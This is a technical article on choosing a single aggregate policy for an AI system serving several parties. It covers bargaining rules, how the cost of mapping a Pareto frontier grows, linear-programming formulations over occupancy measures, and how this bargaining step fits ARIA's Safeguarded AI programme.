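# Computing one aggregate AI policy directly instead of mapping the full Pareto frontier

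## Parties, policies and the two ways to choose a compromise

When an AI system acts for several people or institutions that want different things, someone has to decide how far it serves each of them. A controller for an electricity grid, for example, affects households that want low bills, an operator that wants few faults and neighbours who don't want a new power line. Planners can compute every efficient compromise and let the people affected choose from the full range, or they can first fix a rule for what counts as a good compromise and compute only the policy it selects. The full range gives the parties more information, but the computation it requires grows steeply with the number of parties. Finding a single policy usually takes much less computation, but the parties see only one option.

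### The setting

A *party* is a person, group or institution whose utility the policy must take into account, and $n$ is the number of parties. All parties share one *world model*, a formal model of the environment in which planners can evaluate a policy before anyone runs it. This is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An ordinary Markov decision process also has one reward function. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with $n$ reward functions, so each step yields $n$ numbers. In the survey these numbers represent objectives such as travel time and pollution, while here each number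 is one party's reward.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that tells the AI system what to do in each situation, possibly with randomisation. Party $i$'s utility under $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

$$u_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big],$$

and the *utility vector* of the policy is the list $(u_1(\pi),\dots,u_n(\pi))$.

The same number has a second form that is handier for computation. Let $x_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. This table of numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*, and

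$$u_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

Every party's utility is therefore linear in the occupancy measure $x_\pi$. This measure is the same for all parties, and only the rewards that multiply it differ.

Standard solvers find the best policy for a single reward function, and one run of such a solver is a *planner call*. A planner call can handle several parties if their rewards $r_i$ are first combined into a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $w_i$ is party $i$'s weight. Roijers and colleagues show that the combined problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process and has a deterministic optimal policy.

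Without weights, most pairs of policies have no obvious ranking. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives every party at least as much utility and some party more. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of utility vectors from which no party can gain without a loss to another. A system can also draw one of several policies by lottery at the start and then follow it. Its expected utilities are then the averages of those policies' utilities, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Every point on the frontier can be reached by mixing a few non-random policies in this way. Roijers and colleagues caution that randomising may be inappropriate in some settings, such as the treatment of a patient.

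The *disagreement point* $d$ lists the utilities the parties get if they adopt no joint policy. The *ideal point* $m$ lists the best utility each party could get if the policy were chosen for that party alone. Usually no single policy gives every party its best utility.

A small example makes this concrete. Three parties, A, B and C, have two verified policies to choose from. Policy X gives them utilities (10, 8, 0) and policy Y gives them (0, 2, 6). If they agree on nothing, they get (0, 0, 0). The system runs X with probability $q$ and Y otherwise, so the expected utilities are

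$$(10q,\;\;2+6q,\;\;6-6q).$$

Raising $q$ helps A and B and hurts C. No value of $q$ dominates any other, which means that every $q$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto-efficient, and the frontier is the straight line from Y to X. The ideal point is (10, 8, 6), since A and B do best under X and C does best under Y. So efficiency rules out nothing at all in this case, and the parties need some further principle. (The utilities are expectations. If the lottery takes place only once, C ends up with either 0 or 6, however fair the odds were.)

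### Four rules

The *utilitarian* rule selects the policy with the largest sum of utilities:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_i u_i(\pi).$$

According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), theorists don't usually count this as a bargaining solution, because it can leave a party worse off than if there were no agreement. If C could get a utility of 1 by walking away, X would still have the largest sum in the example, even though it gives C nothing.

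The *egalitarian* rule selects the policy whose worst-off party does best:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_i\,u_i(\pi).$$

Some authors apply the minimum to gains over the disagreement point, which is equivalent when that point is zero for everyone. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), a study of bargaining over general-purpose AI models, argues that with two players, an efficient point that gives both equal utility must be the egalitarian one, since any other efficient point gives one of them less. With three parties, there may be no efficient point at which all utilities are equal. In the example, the egalitarian policy gives A and C 3.75 each and B 4.25, and no mixture of X and Y can turn B's surplus into gains for both A and C.

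The *Nash* rule selects the policy with the largest product of gains over disagreement, among the policies that leave nobody below it:

$$\max_\pi\;\prod_i\big(u_i(\pi)-d_i\big)\qquad\text{with } u_i(\pi)\ge d_i\text{ for every }i.$$

A product is small whenever one factor is close to zero, so the rule never leaves a party with no gain if all of them can gain together. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* lists the four conditions that justify the rule. The result should be efficient. Parties in identical positions should get identical utilities. Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility scale should not change the outcome. And removing options that the rule would not have chosen anyway should not change the choice, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's product is the only rule that meets all four. A separate argument for it is that when two parties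 take turns making offers and lose very little from delay, the split they reach approaches the Nash solution.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule looks at how much each party could possibly have gained, and selects the policy that guarantees everyone the largest common fraction of it:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t}\;t\qquad\text{with } u_i(\pi)-d_i\;\ge\;t\,(m_i-d_i)\text{ for every }i.$$

As *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) explains, the rule drops Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives and seeks to equalise the parties' proportional benefits. For two parties, a monotonicity condition replaces that axiom, under which new options never lower a party's utility if they leave the other party's best possible outcome unchanged. With three or more parties, making the fractions exactly equal may be inefficient, so the formula guarantees each party *at least* the fraction $t$,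 and some may get more.

The four rules give four different answers in the example.

| Rule | Probability $q$ of running X | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 0.375 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Nash | 0.623 | 6.23 | 5.74 | 2.26 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Depending on the rule, C's utility ranges from 0 to 3.75 and A's from 3.75 to 10. All four policies are efficient, so the parties cannot determine by computation which rule they should have adopted.

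### Which rules compare utilities between parties

A utility function represents one party's preferences, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. The utilitarian rule adds A's utility to C's, which only makes sense if a unit for A means as much as a unit for C. The egalitarian rule also requires comparable levels, unless it uses gains over disagreement, which require only comparable units.

Suppose C switches to a unit one tenth the size, so that its 6 under policy Y becomes 60. Nothing about C's preferences has changed. Yet the utilitarian answer jumps from $q=1$ to $q=0$, and the egalitarian answer moves from 0.375 to 0.879. The Nash answer stays at 0.623, because the factor of ten multiplies the product at every $q$ and leaves the maximum in place. The Kalai–Smorodinsky answer stays at 0.5, because the factor appears in both C's gain and C's largest possible gain and cancels. (*When Is a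 Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) has it that Kalai–Smorodinsky gives up this invariance. That is a mistake, as the cancellation shows.)

The two rules still depend on the shape of the parties' utility functions, even though they don't depend on their scale. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* divides a pie between a risk-neutral agent, who values a share $x$ at $x$, and a risk-averse one, who values the remainder at $\sqrt{1-x}$. The Nash product is largest at $x=2/3$, which leaves the risk-averse agent a third of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the risk-neutral agent 0.618 and the other 0.382. Under both rules, the risk-averse agent gets less than half because of the shape of its utility function, which a change of unit would not alter.

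### Choosing before or after seeing the options

Roijers and colleagues distinguish situations by what the planners know and when they know it. For example, a public transport system may have to trade off delay against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning every day may be infeasible, so it makes sense to compute a set of policies in advance and pick one once the day's price is known. In other cases, nobody can ever specify the trade-off. A committee or legislature whose members have different agendas may be unable to say how much a beautiful view is worth compared with a faster train line. For such users, Roijers and colleagues recommend computing the set and letting them choose from it. Their reason, which is probably the best argument for mapping the frontier, is that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual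 alternatives.

If the parties have already agreed on a rule, they need only one policy, not the whole set. A rule is also attractive because parties can sometimes accept it before they know whom it will favour. But computing the policy may no longer be an ordinary planning problem. The utilitarian rule is a weighted sum with equal weights, so a single planner call solves it. The other three rules are not weighted sums, and their answers may require a lottery. In the example, any weighted sum of utilities is linear in $q$, so its maximum lies at X or at Y unless the weights satisfy $10w_A+6w_B=6w_C$, in which case every mixture ties. Weights like these, under which the chosen policy also maximises the weighted sum, are the policy's *supporting weights*. Even with these weights, the weighted sum alone does not determine that $q$ should be 0.623 rather than 0.5.

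### Why the choice arises in guaranteed-safe AI

Proposals for AI with quantitative safety guarantees raise this question in practice. One such proposal is *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It centres on a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only after a check against a world model and a safety specification, such as an upper bound on the probability that the system injures someone. An AI searches for a proof that the system meets the bound, and a much simpler program checks the proof.

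Many different policies can pass such a check. Verifying that X and Y are both safe enough doesn't determine how often the system should run each. But a world model good enough to support a safety proof may also be good enough to estimate how much each party values each policy, provided the parties can state their preferences in the model's terms.

Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, had sketched a procedure for this step by December 2022 in a draft titled *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Reinforcement learning trains policies inside the world model for various weightings of the stakeholders' formal preferences. A "bargaining solver" then calculates each policy's utility to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. The solution may be randomised, using a public source of random numbers that anyone can verify. The stakeholders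 then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it by something like a weighted majority vote.

This falls between the two approaches. The training stage samples the frontier without mapping all of it, and the solver then applies a rule to the sample. The draft describes reports on the winning policy and the status quo (roughly, the disagreement point), but doesn't mention any on the efficient policies that lost. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie) points out that someone first has to decide who the stakeholders are, who represents them, how much weight each gets and how to evaluate their gains and losses. A solver takes all of these decisions as input.

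In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the draft as largely outdated by the ARIA thesis, but the thesis kept the bargaining step. Version 1.1 assigns it to an area called TA1.4, "sociotechnical integration", whose tasks include suggesting "quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML". Dalrymple warned that a recipe for AI that certifiably obeys arbitrary specifications is risky if the people affected had too little say in those specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for proposals allocated £3.4 million to the first phase of TA1.4. Its example problems included methods for exploring the Pareto frontier and for finding a policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations", so the call allowed both approaches. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on TA1.4 lists six teams. The project closest to the bargaining question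 is Markus Brill's at the University of Warwick, which uses social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to aggregate safety preferences.

ARIA later cancelled the programme's machine-learning area, which was to have developed the certifiable policies, according to its *Safeguarded AI* list of past calls. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, that the area's £18 million went to tools for mathematical modelling and verification because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Applications now focus on cybersecurity, and a planned second call for cyber-physical applications will not go ahead, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

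TA1.4 remains, as does the request for quantitative bargaining solutions, but the in-house effort to train policies that could have used those solutions is gone. The new text ties bargaining mainly to writing specifications, for instance of how much risk is acceptable. Ammann also wants methods that work with partial or uncertain information about the parties' preferences and attitudes to risk, whereas all four formulas above treat each party's utility as a known number.

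## Why mapping the frontier becomes unaffordable as parties are added

If the system in the example served only A and B, the frontier would be a single point, because policy X gives both of them more than policy Y. Once C joins, Y becomes efficient too, and so does every lottery between X and Y. New parties often enlarge the frontier in this way, because a policy that is worse for all the existing parties may be the best one for the new party. How quickly the required computation grows depends on how planners compute the frontier and how accurate it has to be.

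### Two ways to map a frontier

The most direct method is to call the planner on many weight vectors and collect the policies it returns. Suppose the weights of A, B and C are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, which allows 66 combinations. The 66 calls find only two policies, with the planner returning X for 51 combinations and Y for 13, and X and Y tying for the other two.

Planners can avoid most of this waste by using earlier results to choose each weight vector. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) gives an algorithm for doing this. Each call returns a policy that reaches the largest possible weighted sum, and no achievable utility vector can exceed that sum under the same weights. The algorithm picks its next weights where the policies found so far fall well short of these bounds, and it stops when the remaining gaps are small enough.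 In the example, five calls are enough. Three each put all the weight on a different party, and two use the weights (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.375, 0, 0.625), at which X and Y tie. If none of the five finds anything better than X or Y, no other weights can, because the best achievable weighted sum is a convex function of the weights.

The other method moves along the frontier itself. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, start from the shape of the set of achievable utility vectors. It is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners, or vertices, come from deterministic policies. Li and colleagues prove that two vertices joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in only one state, provided the process can start in any state. Their algorithm works as follows:

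1. One planner call with arbitrary positive weights finds a first vertex.
2. The algorithm evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state. With 8 states and 7 actions, there are 8 × 6 = 48 of them.
3. It drops the dominated ones and works out which faces of the polytope meet at the current vertex.
4. It keeps the faces that lie on the frontier, which are those whose points all maximise the same weighted sum with positive weights. Their other vertices join a queue, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the queue is empty.

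The number of iterations therefore equals the number of vertices on the frontier. Step 4 matters only with three or more parties. With two, a planner can connect neighbouring vertices with straight lines. However, Li and colleagues show a model with three objectives and only 4 states in which one vertex lies on an efficient edge but not on any efficient face, which is hard to see from a list of vertices.

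*Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier exact method, which also changes one state's action at a time, to trade off a policy's worst, average and best cases. This method can collect many policies that later turn out to be dominated, so in the worst case its computation grows exponentially with the number of states, even if few efficient policies remain at the end. The search by Li and colleagues stays on the frontier throughout.

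Li and colleagues recovered the full frontier in every test with three objectives, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions. They also report that their method is more efficient than an adaptive-weights method, which needs a new planner call for every vertex. These models are too small to establish which method is better for a large world model. With a million states and ten actions, step 2 would require nine million evaluations per vertex, and a planner call may well take less computation than that. Both methods have to visit every vertex, so neither is practical when there are too many.

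### Two parties and many states

The number of efficient policies can explode even with two parties. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with $N+1$ states in a row. In each of the first $N$ states, the system chooses which party receives a reward, and the rewards are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{N-1}$. Nothing more is at stake in the last state. The rewards always add up to $2^N-1$, so the possible utility vectors are

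$$(x,\;2^N-1-x),\qquad x=0,1,\dots,2^N-1.$$

For example, with $N=3$ the rewards are 1, 2 and 4, and the eight possible outcomes are (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on up to (7, 0). Every whole number from 0 to 7 is the sum of exactly one selection of these rewards, so each combination of choices gives a different outcome. The outcomes all lie on the line $x+y=2^N-1$, so they are all efficient. With 21 states there are $2^{20}$ efficient outcomes, more than a million.

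Lotteries make this example easy because the whole line consists of mixtures of two policies, one giving everything to the first party and the other giving everything to the second. The explosion is therefore a problem where a lottery is unacceptable, which Roijers and colleagues think may be the case in medical treatment.

Other models are hard even with lotteries. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) constructs models with $k$ states and two objectives whose frontier has at least $k^{c\log k}$ vertices for some constant $c>0$. This number grows more slowly than $2^k$ but faster than any fixed power of $k$, so no algorithm can list all the vertices in polynomial time. The construction starts from a known family of route-finding problems in which every road has two costs, such as time and money, and the number of efficient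 routes grows at this rate. It then turns each route into a policy and each cost into the probability of missing a target.

Planners can avoid this by accepting a small error. A list of policies is accurate to within 10% if, for every achievable utility vector, raising the utilities of some policy on the list by 10% would make it at least as good for every party. Perny and colleagues calculate a cautious upper bound of 146 policies for the example with a million outcomes. In a variant with at least half a billion efficient outcomes, they found a list of 8 policies with the same accuracy. So with two parties, planners can map the frontier approximately even when there are many states.

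### Many parties at the same accuracy

The figure of 146 comes from a counting argument by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), which Perny and colleagues summarise. Divide the first party's utility scale into bands, each ending 10% above where it starts. If utilities range from 1 to $K$, about $\log K/\log 1.1$ bands cover the scale. Do the same for every party except the last, and for each combination of bands keep the policy that is best for the last party. With $n$ parties and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the list then has at most

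$$\left\lceil\frac{\log K}{\log(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil^{\,n-1}$$

policies. For $K=2^{20}$ and a tolerance of 10%, this is 146 for two parties, 21,316 for three and about 454 million for five. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) showed that the approach carries over to Markov decision processes with discounted rewards. For a fixed number of parties, an algorithm can build the list in time polynomial in the number of states and in $1/\varepsilon$, but the time is exponential in $n$.

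These are upper limits, and real frontiers may need far fewer policies. But a simple problem shows that exponential growth can be unavoidable. Suppose 20 parties share one unit of reward. Any policy that gives a tenth to each of ten parties is efficient, and there are 184,756 such policies. To come within 10% of one of them, a policy on the list must give at least 1/11 to each of the same ten parties. At most 11 parties can get that much, so each policy on the list can approximate at most 11 of these policies. The list therefore needs at least 16,796 entries. With ten parties in total, the same argument gives a minimum of 252.

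Yet this frontier has only 20 vertices, each a policy that gives everything to one party, and lotteries over those 20 policies produce every efficient outcome exactly. A computer can easily store them. But the parties would have to choose 20 lottery probabilities, whereas mapping was attractive because it let them choose among actual alternatives.

A regular grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has $\binom{n+9}{10}$ points for $n$ parties, because each point is one way to divide ten tenths among them.

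| Parties | Weight vectors | Time at one second per planner call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 1,001 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 92,378 | 26 hours |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | 232 days |

These numbers are for one rather wasteful method and aren't a lower bound on the work. Many weight vectors return the same policy, and adaptive methods skip most of them, as in the example with A, B and C. The calls can also run in parallel. But even at this size, the grid may be too coarse. With 20 parties, equal weights would be 0.05 each, so the grid misses the utilitarian policy's weights. Halving the step to include them raises the number of weight vectors to about 69 billion.

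### Asking about one point

In probabilistic model checking, which verifies properties of systems that involve chance, researchers distinguish several kinds of query about the same model. An *achievability query* checks whether some policy meets a list of targets, for example at least 5 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. A *numerical query* finds the highest value one quantity can reach while the others meet their targets. A *Pareto query* computes the whole frontier.

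The first question, whether some policy meets a given set of targets, is easy in theory. Etessami and colleagues reduce it to a linear program, at least when each objective is the probability of reaching certain end states, and solve it in time polynomial in the combined size of the model and the query. Each additional party adds one inequality to the program rather than another dimension to explore. Solving the program also yields a policy that meets the targets, if one exists.

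Forejt and colleagues answer achievability queries with planner calls. Their algorithm searches for weights under which the target scores higher than every policy found so far, then calls the planner to find the best policy under those weights. If that policy scores lower than the target, the target is unachievable. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the policy to its collection and stops once a lottery over the collection meets the target. In the three-party example, (5, 5, 3) takes two calls, which find X and Y, because an even lottery between them gives exactly these utilities. The target (6, 5, 3) takes a third call, which shows that it is unachievable because it scores 4.125 under weights (0.375, 0, 0.625), while the best policies, X and Y, score only 3.75.

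The algorithm can need exponentially many calls in the worst case, but it needed few in the tests. Forejt and colleagues built it into the model checker PRISM. One test case was a protocol in which agents form teams to carry out tasks, and its largest version had 907,993 states.

| Objectives | Numerical query | Whole Pareto curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 calls, 5.7 seconds | 6 calls, 12.7 seconds |
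| 3 | 2 calls, 9.5 seconds | 57 calls, 141.8 seconds |

Adding the third objective multiplied the number of calls needed to compute the curve by more than nine, but left the number for the numerical query unchanged. Smaller versions of the protocol show a similar jump. But this is only one protocol, and all the other test cases had two objectives. Forejt and colleagues say their method extends to any number of objectives in theory, but their implementation handled at most three.

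Searching for only part of the frontier saves time, even if the answer is still a set of policies. Perny and colleagues looked only for the efficient policies that cannot be made fairer by shifting utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one. On random models with 50 states and three objectives, approximating the full frontier and then filtering it took 169 seconds at a tolerance of 10%, while searching for the fair policies directly took 4.8 seconds.

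### A safety proof for every policy on offer

In a scheme like Dalrymple's, finding a policy is only part of the work, because the gatekeeper also needs a safety proof. The parties can choose freely from a frontier only if every policy on it already has a proof. Otherwise they may settle on a compromise and then learn that the system can't run it.

If X and Y each cause an injury with a probability of at most one in a million, so does any lottery between them, because its injury probability is an average of theirs. Two proofs therefore cover all four policies that the rules selected in the example. In general, mapping the frontier requires a proof for each vertex but not for the points between vertices, so a frontier with 57 vertices requires 57 proofs. A single efficient compromise among $n$ parties never has to mix more than $n$ deterministic policies, so it needs at most $n$ proofs, however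 many vertices the frontier has. For a complex system, each proof is likely to take far longer than a planner call, so the difference in the number of proofs may matter more than the planning time.

### When mapping is affordable

With two parties, a full map may take little more computation than a single answer. The largest model that Forejt and colleagues tested was a task scheduler with about 2.5 million states that traded off completion time against energy use. A numerical query took 8 calls and 66 minutes. The whole curve, which gives the user every trade-off between the two objectives, took 10 calls and 89 minutes, about a third longer. Even a long computation may be worthwhile if a policy will run for years, as Scheftelowitsch and colleagues argue for decision problems that rarely change.

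Mapping the frontier is also easier than the number of parties suggests if many of them care about the same few things. Suppose a thousand households all want low bills and few power cuts, and differ only in how they weight the two. Each household's reward is then a weighted sum of the same two reward functions, and so is any weighted sum over all thousand. Planners can map the trade-off between bills and power cuts with 11 weight vectors in steps of 0.1, and every policy that is efficient for the households lies on that two-dimensional frontier. Adding the grid operator and the neighbours from the opening example brings the total to perhaps four interests.

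A finished map can be reused. Forejt and colleagues note that a stored curve can answer further achievability and numerical queries without new model checking, and Li and colleagues make the same case for preferences that shift over time. If A, B and C switch from the Nash rule to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they can read the new policy off the frontier they already have. They would have to start again if the world model changed. Adding a party also limits reuse. Planners can work out what each stored policy is worth to the newcomer, but they won't have stored the policies that were dominated before the newcomer arrived, and one of those may be the newcomer's favourite, as Y was for C.

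## The utilitarian and egalitarian policies as linear programs

A linear program maximizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Every party's utility is linear in the occupancy measure, so planners can solve for the occupancy measure directly under either the utilitarian or the egalitarian rule, without mapping the frontier or listing policies.

### The occupancy measure as the unknown

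The program has one variable $x(s,a)$ for each pair of a state and an action. Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, because the system can only be in a state if it starts there or moves there. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. The variables must satisfy $x(s,a)\ge 0$ and, for every state $s$,

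$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The left side is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$. The right side adds up the visits at the start and the visits that follow from an earlier step. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these flow constraints, and every table that satisfies them belongs to some policy. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes this two-way correspondence from a theorem in Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. To recover the policy from a solution, planners divide each entry by the total for its state:

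$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}.$$

If the total is zero, the system never visits that state, and any action will do.

The recovered policy may randomise in individual states, whereas the lotteries between X and Y took place once, at the start. Both give the same expected utilities if planners average the occupancy measures, but averaging the action probabilities can give the wrong result. Suppose a project pays 1 if the system continues at two successive checkpoints, and nothing if it stops at either. One policy always continues and the other always stops. Without discounting, a fair lottery between them is worth 1/2, but a policy that continues with probability 1/2 at each checkpoint is worth only 1/4. The policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measure continues with probability 1/2 at the first checkpoint and with certainty at the second, because only the policy that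 always continues ever gets there. It is therefore worth 1/2, the same as the lottery. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, define mixtures of policies through their occupancy measures for this reason.

For the example with A, B and C, the world model needs only one starting state with two actions. Action X gives the parties (10, 8, 0), action Y gives them (0, 2, 6), and both end the process. The flow constraint is then $x(X)+x(Y)=1$, and $x(X)$ is the probability $q$.

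Safety limits fit into the same program if they apply to expected totals. For instance, an upper limit on the expected discounted number of injuries adds one linear inequality. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the general form for any number of such limits.

### What the cost depends on

For a world model with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the linear program has $|S|\times|A|$ variables and $|S|$ flow constraints. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, since a policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another. Solvers can solve a linear program in time polynomial in its size, without enumerating these exponentially many policies. But the program still grows with the world model, which can have an enormous number of states.

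A test problem in *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows both effects. An inspector looks after five warehouses, each in a normal, risky or incident stage, and can check at most one at a time. This gives $3^5=243$ states and 6 actions. The model grows as follows with more warehouses.

| Warehouses | States | Variables in the program | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
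| 5 | 243 | 1,458 | about $10^{189}$ |
| 10 | 59,049 | 649,539 | about $10^{61{,}493}$ |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 73 billion | about $10^{4.6\text{ billion}}$ |

The program for five warehouses is tiny, but the one for twenty is far too large to write down, so planners would have to use iterative methods.

Each party adds much less to the program, only a table of rewards and, under the egalitarian rule, one constraint. With five warehouses, going from ten parties to a thousand raises the number of constraints in the egalitarian program from 253 to 1,243 and leaves the number of variables at 1,459.

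This holds only if a single system acts on behalf of everyone. Mandal and Gan point out that if each party also chooses its own actions, the program needs a variable for every combination of those actions. The program's size therefore grows exponentially with the number of parties. With ten parties and six actions each, there are about 60 million combinations per state.

### The utilitarian policy

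The sum of the parties' utilities is

$$\sum_i u_i=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\sum_i r_i(s,a),$$

so planners can add up the $n$ reward functions and make one planner call on the result. Adding a party costs one more addition per table entry.

In the example, the total is $10q+(2+6q)+(6-6q)=8+10q$. It is largest at $q=1$, where the system always runs X and the utilities are (10, 8, 0).

If two more parties, D and E, join with the same utilities as C, policy X still has a total of 18, but Y now has $0+2+6+6+6=20$. The system switches to Y, so A drops from 10 to 0 and B from 8 to 2. This is the right result if D and E are two more people whose interests count equally, but it is a problem if C is an organisation that has registered its subsidiaries as separate parties. The egalitarian policy would not change, because adding copies of C does not change the lowest utility under any policy.

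Multiplying C's utilities by three has the same effect as adding D and E, so the number of parties and the units of their utilities affect the result in the same way. The designers can use this deliberately. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that weights in the sum can stand for the number of individuals each party represents. But someone then has to justify the weights, just as they would the list of parties.

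### Scaling each party to its own range

A common way to stop arbitrary units from deciding the outcome is to rescale each party's utility so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1:

$$\tilde u_i=\frac{u_i-\min_\pi u_i(\pi)}{\max_\pi u_i(\pi)-\min_\pi u_i(\pi)}.$$

Finding each party's maximum takes one planner call with that party's reward function alone, so the maxima take $n$ extra calls. If the bottom of the range is already known, for example because the designers use the disagreement point, no further calls are needed. Otherwise, finding the minima takes another $n$ calls with the signs of the rewards reversed. The disagreement point may be a better choice than the minimum, since a party's worst possible policy could be an act of sabotage that nobody would propose. The $n$ maxima also make up the ideal point, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires.

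After scaling, X gives the three parties (1, 1, 0) and Y gives them (0, 0, 1), so X still wins 2 to 1. If C switches to a unit one tenth the size, these numbers stay the same. The extra votes of D and E still matter, since they would make Y win 3 to 2.

Hall and colleagues warn that scaling lets options nobody would choose change the result. Suppose a new policy Z becomes available that gives A 50 and the others nothing. A's 10 under X is now a fifth of its range, and B's range now starts at 0. The scaled totals become 1.2 for X, 1.25 for Y and 1 for Z, so the system switches from X to Y. Although Z comes last, adding it makes A lose everything it had under X. This sensitivity also gives the parties a reason to argue about which far-fetched policies belong in the world model.

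### The egalitarian policy

The smallest of several utilities is not a linear function of the occupancy measure, but one extra variable takes care of that. Let $v$ be a level that every party must reach, and make it as high as possible:

$$\max_{x,\,v}\;v\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ge v\quad\text{for every party } i,$$

together with the flow constraints. Mandal and Gan use this program, with one added variable and $n$ added inequalities, for a system that runs for a fixed number of steps.

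In the example, $v$ can't exceed $10q$, $2+6q$ or $6-6q$, the limits for A, B and C. Raising $q$ relaxes the limits for A and B and tightens the limit for C, so the best $q$ is where C's limit meets the lower of the other two. A's limit meets C's when $10q=6-6q$, which gives $q=0.375$ and $v=3.75$. B gets 4.25 there, so its limit doesn't bind. The solver also returns a multiplier for each party's inequality, and these multipliers are supporting weights for the policy.

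An ordinary planner usually works backwards through the states, picking the best action in each according to the rewards that follow. It cannot maximise the minimum directly because, under the egalitarian rule, the best action in one state depends on who is worst off overall, which depends on what the system does in all the other states. Hall and colleagues therefore formulate the problem with occupancy measures.

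The egalitarian solution usually includes a little randomisation. If a linear program has an optimal solution and its feasible set has corners, at least one corner is optimal. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) counts the constraints for systems without discounting and shows that a corner has at most as many positive entries as there are states. With discounting, the same count gives one action per visited state, so the utilitarian policy doesn't need to randomise. The egalitarian inequalities allow at most $n-1$ more positive entries. For ten parties and five warehouses, a corner solution therefore randomises in at most nine of the 243 states.

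The program raises the lowest *expected* utility, which may not be what the parties had in mind. Hall and colleagues give the example of two agents who must do a task twice. Each time, the controller can assign it to one agent, who loses 10 units of utility, or split it, in which case both lose 8. If they take turns, each loses 10 in total. If a coin flip decides each time, each loses 10 on average, so the two methods rank equally under the egalitarian rule. But half the time, the coin assigns the task to the same agent twice, and that agent loses 20. To prevent this, planners can include each party's accumulated losses in the state, which makes the world model larger.

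### Leximin

Maximizing the minimum can select a policy even when a better one exists. Suppose two policies give three parties (2, 3, 9) and (2, 7, 9), and no policy can give the first party more than 2. Both policies have a minimum of 2, so both are optimal and the solver may return the first, even though the other policy would give the second party 7 instead of 3 without making anyone worse off.

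A simple fix is to solve a second program that maximises the sum of utilities among the policies that give everyone at least 2. This selects (2, 7, 9), with a total of 18 rather than 14, and the result is always efficient. However, the second program gives the badly off no priority once everyone has the minimum. If (2, 3, 20) were also available, the program would select it because its total is 25, and the second party would be back at 3.

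*Leximin* extends the egalitarian approach by maximising the smallest utility, then the second smallest without reducing the smallest, and so on. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, trace this to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know their own position in society would choose the policy under which the worst-off do best. Once the position of the worst-off is settled, the same argument applies to the next worst-off.

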